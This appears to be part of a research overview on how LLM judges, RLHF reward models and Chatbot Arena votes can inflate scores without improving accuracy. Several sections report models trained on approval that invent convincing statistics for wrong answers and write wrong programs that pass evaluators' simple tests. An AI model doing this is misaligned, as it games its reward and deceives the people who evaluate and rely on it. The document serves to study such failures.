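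Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This worked because it solved 93% of the problems itself when allowed to reason. On the coding problems, the same rule cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 points to 23 but raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64, because most of the small judge's own solutions were wrong. As on the finance questions, the remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem, so it is least useful on hard tasks, where wrong answers are most common and scores can inflate the most.

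### Training on human approval

People can be the scorer too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which answers people will approve, then trains the candidate model to score highly with it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this made models more persuasive without making them more accurate.

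The model did two tasks. It answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and it wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program, and earned more when they were right. For the stories, the team tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes.

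| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers with wrong answers. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

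Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the story task. The original code cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it couldn't check whether an answer was correct. Together, these faults kept the candidate model from learning to answer correctly. When they reran the original set-up, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

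They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model, and had it reason before answering. Training against the reward model built from Arena votes now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the shortened stories back, the newer model learned little beyond guessing.

This overturns the original conclusion for one of the three set-ups. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain with the other two rewards or repeat the human study, so nobody has shown whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors harder to spot. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators don't know everything either. That is true of some evaluators, but it means the 2024 figures apply to a scorer with almost no way to tell right from wrong. Scorers in standard RLHF usually have more information.

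### Passing tests without doing the task

The programming half of the 2024 study also shows a checkable reward going wrong. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually tried a program on two or three simple cases, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This scorer imitated people very well. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators.

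The trained model wrote wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. Its code was also harder to read, which made evaluators rely on their tests even more. In one example, the trained model's program looked correct to the evaluator but passed only 26.8% of the full tests, while the evaluator rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3%. Part of this may again come from the set-up. Chandna and colleagues found that the training truncated around 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which favours dense code.

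When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less. But checkable rewards are safer only as far as the check covers the task. Training on a single test of the counting function would reward a function that always returns 130 as much as a real solution. Training on the biology check that ignored wrong genes would reward a model for listing every gene it knows. A second set of tests kept out of training, like the hidden check on GSM8K, exposes hard-coded answers, but it won't expose the gene listing if both sets use the same faulty scoring formula.

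### Chatbot Arena in 2025

Developers can also test several variants of a model and select the one that wins the most votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena over three months before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Google had ten private models there in the same period. Only the score of the released version had to become public.

Trying many variants of a model raises the best score even if the variants are all identical. Suppose each measured score has a margin of error of 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies will then score about 20 points above its true strength on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a small test of this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, which employs several of the researchers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two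 different variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, and that the paper's simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much variants differ. (The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.) LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. That is a reasonable estimate of the gain from luck, but it leaves out the lasting advantage of picking the variant that voters like most, which LMArena regards as a legitimate use of the site.

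Llama 4 showed how large that advantage can be. Meta entered a special version, and LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its answers in the 2,000 comparisons that LMArena released were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The public version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

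Access to Arena votes and prompts may also help developers raise their scores. The Cohere-led team trained a model on instruction data with and without Arena conversations. Increasing the Arena share from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show a gain on the live site. But those prompts came from the site, and a gain that appears mainly on them looks more like adaptation to Arena prompts than a general improvement.

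The site, now called Arena, has changed a lot since then. The table is based on Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) and its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| When | What the operators changed | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | They limit votes from the most repeated prompts and drop chats that ask a model to identify itself | Repetition and voters who know the model |
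| September 2025 | They remove votes from users with anomalous voting patterns | Arbitrary votes |
| September 2025 | They label a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release | Lucky scores |
| By April 2026 | A developer whose model appears on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that the two are identical | Special versions |
| July 2026 | They offer an optional ranking that includes factual accuracy | Convincing errors |

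The policy still lets developers test several private variants and shares those results only with the developer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had called for a strict limit, such as three at a time, and for publishing every score. New votes after release remove the effect of luck, but a model tuned to voters' taste will keep its lead. That lead may be deserved for advice about the letter to the brother, but it is weak evidence of which models get 130 on the counting problem.

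The factual ranking is the most direct answer to that. For a sample of battles, software picks out the claims that can be checked on the web, AI search agents estimate how likely each is to be true, and the ranking combines the result with the votes, giving accuracy a weight of 25% by default. After checking over 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, which shows that votes leave out most of what the fact-checkers measure. Most of the top models also lost points as the weight on factuality rose. That alone doesn't prove that developers had gamed the votes, because models chosen for topping one list will usually do less well on any other list that is only weakly related to it.

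### Does training on one kind of task help with the other?

The controlled study *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, May 2026) contradicts the evidence so far, which suggested that optimising for approval threatens accuracy. The researchers trained the same base model, Qwen3-4B, with the same method on 5,000 prompts at a time, and varied only the prompts and the reward. The reward came either from a checker, which gave a point if the final answer matched a reference, or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing a reference.

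The first three columns show accuracy on competition problems (MATH-500 and three years of the AIME) and on short programming tasks (HumanEval). The last two show win rates on chat prompts, judged by an LLM.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths prompts, checker | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
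| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 12.9% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |

Training on chat for human preference improved maths scores almost as much as training on maths did, except on the AIME, the hardest test. Maths training with a checker carried over to chat less completely, producing about 70% of chat training's gain on Arena-Hard and 45% on AlpacaEval. More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, drawn from many subjects, scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two chat tests.

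Such different kinds of training probably gave similar results in mathematics because they mostly brought out ability the base model already had. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain. A model that has already had this training may have much less ability left to bring out.

The chat scores need more caution because no people judged the answers. An LLM judge and a reward model trained on human preferences may favour the same features in an answer, and models can learn to exploit this, as described above. Length and formatting don't explain the result, since chat training still led maths training by 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard with style control.

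The training method mattered more than the subject. In the same study, training the model to imitate worked examples, instead of rewarding its own attempts, made it worse. Training on 5,000 maths solutions lowered the MATH-500 score to 65.8%, and training on 5,000 conversations lowered it to 46.2% and Arena-Hard to 12.6%. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found the same pattern in more than 20 open models tuned for mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other tasks much better than those trained on examples, which often got worse outside mathematics. Those models differed in other ways too, so the controlled study is stronger evidence. Training on other subjects can also improve mathematics. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), a model trained on questions with reference answers improved at mathematics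 even though the team had removed every maths question from the training data.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which approval rose and accuracy didn't. Whether the model had room to become more accurate may explain most of the difference. Zhou's model had to answer without reasoning, and even rewarding it for correct answers added only three points. Wen's model usually couldn't see the part of the story that held the answer. In both cases, being more convincing was almost the only way to score higher. The models in Yin's study and in the corrected story experiment could become much more accurate, and an imperfect reward was enough to make them so.

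On that reading, preference training helps accuracy early on and becomes riskier as the easy gains run out. The second round of *RSI Arena* fits this pattern. Voter feedback improved human ratings for most of the assistants, which had already been trained, but barely changed their benchmark results. However, all these experiments used small or mid-sized models and fairly short training, and none followed one model from a stage where accuracy rises to a stage where only approval does.
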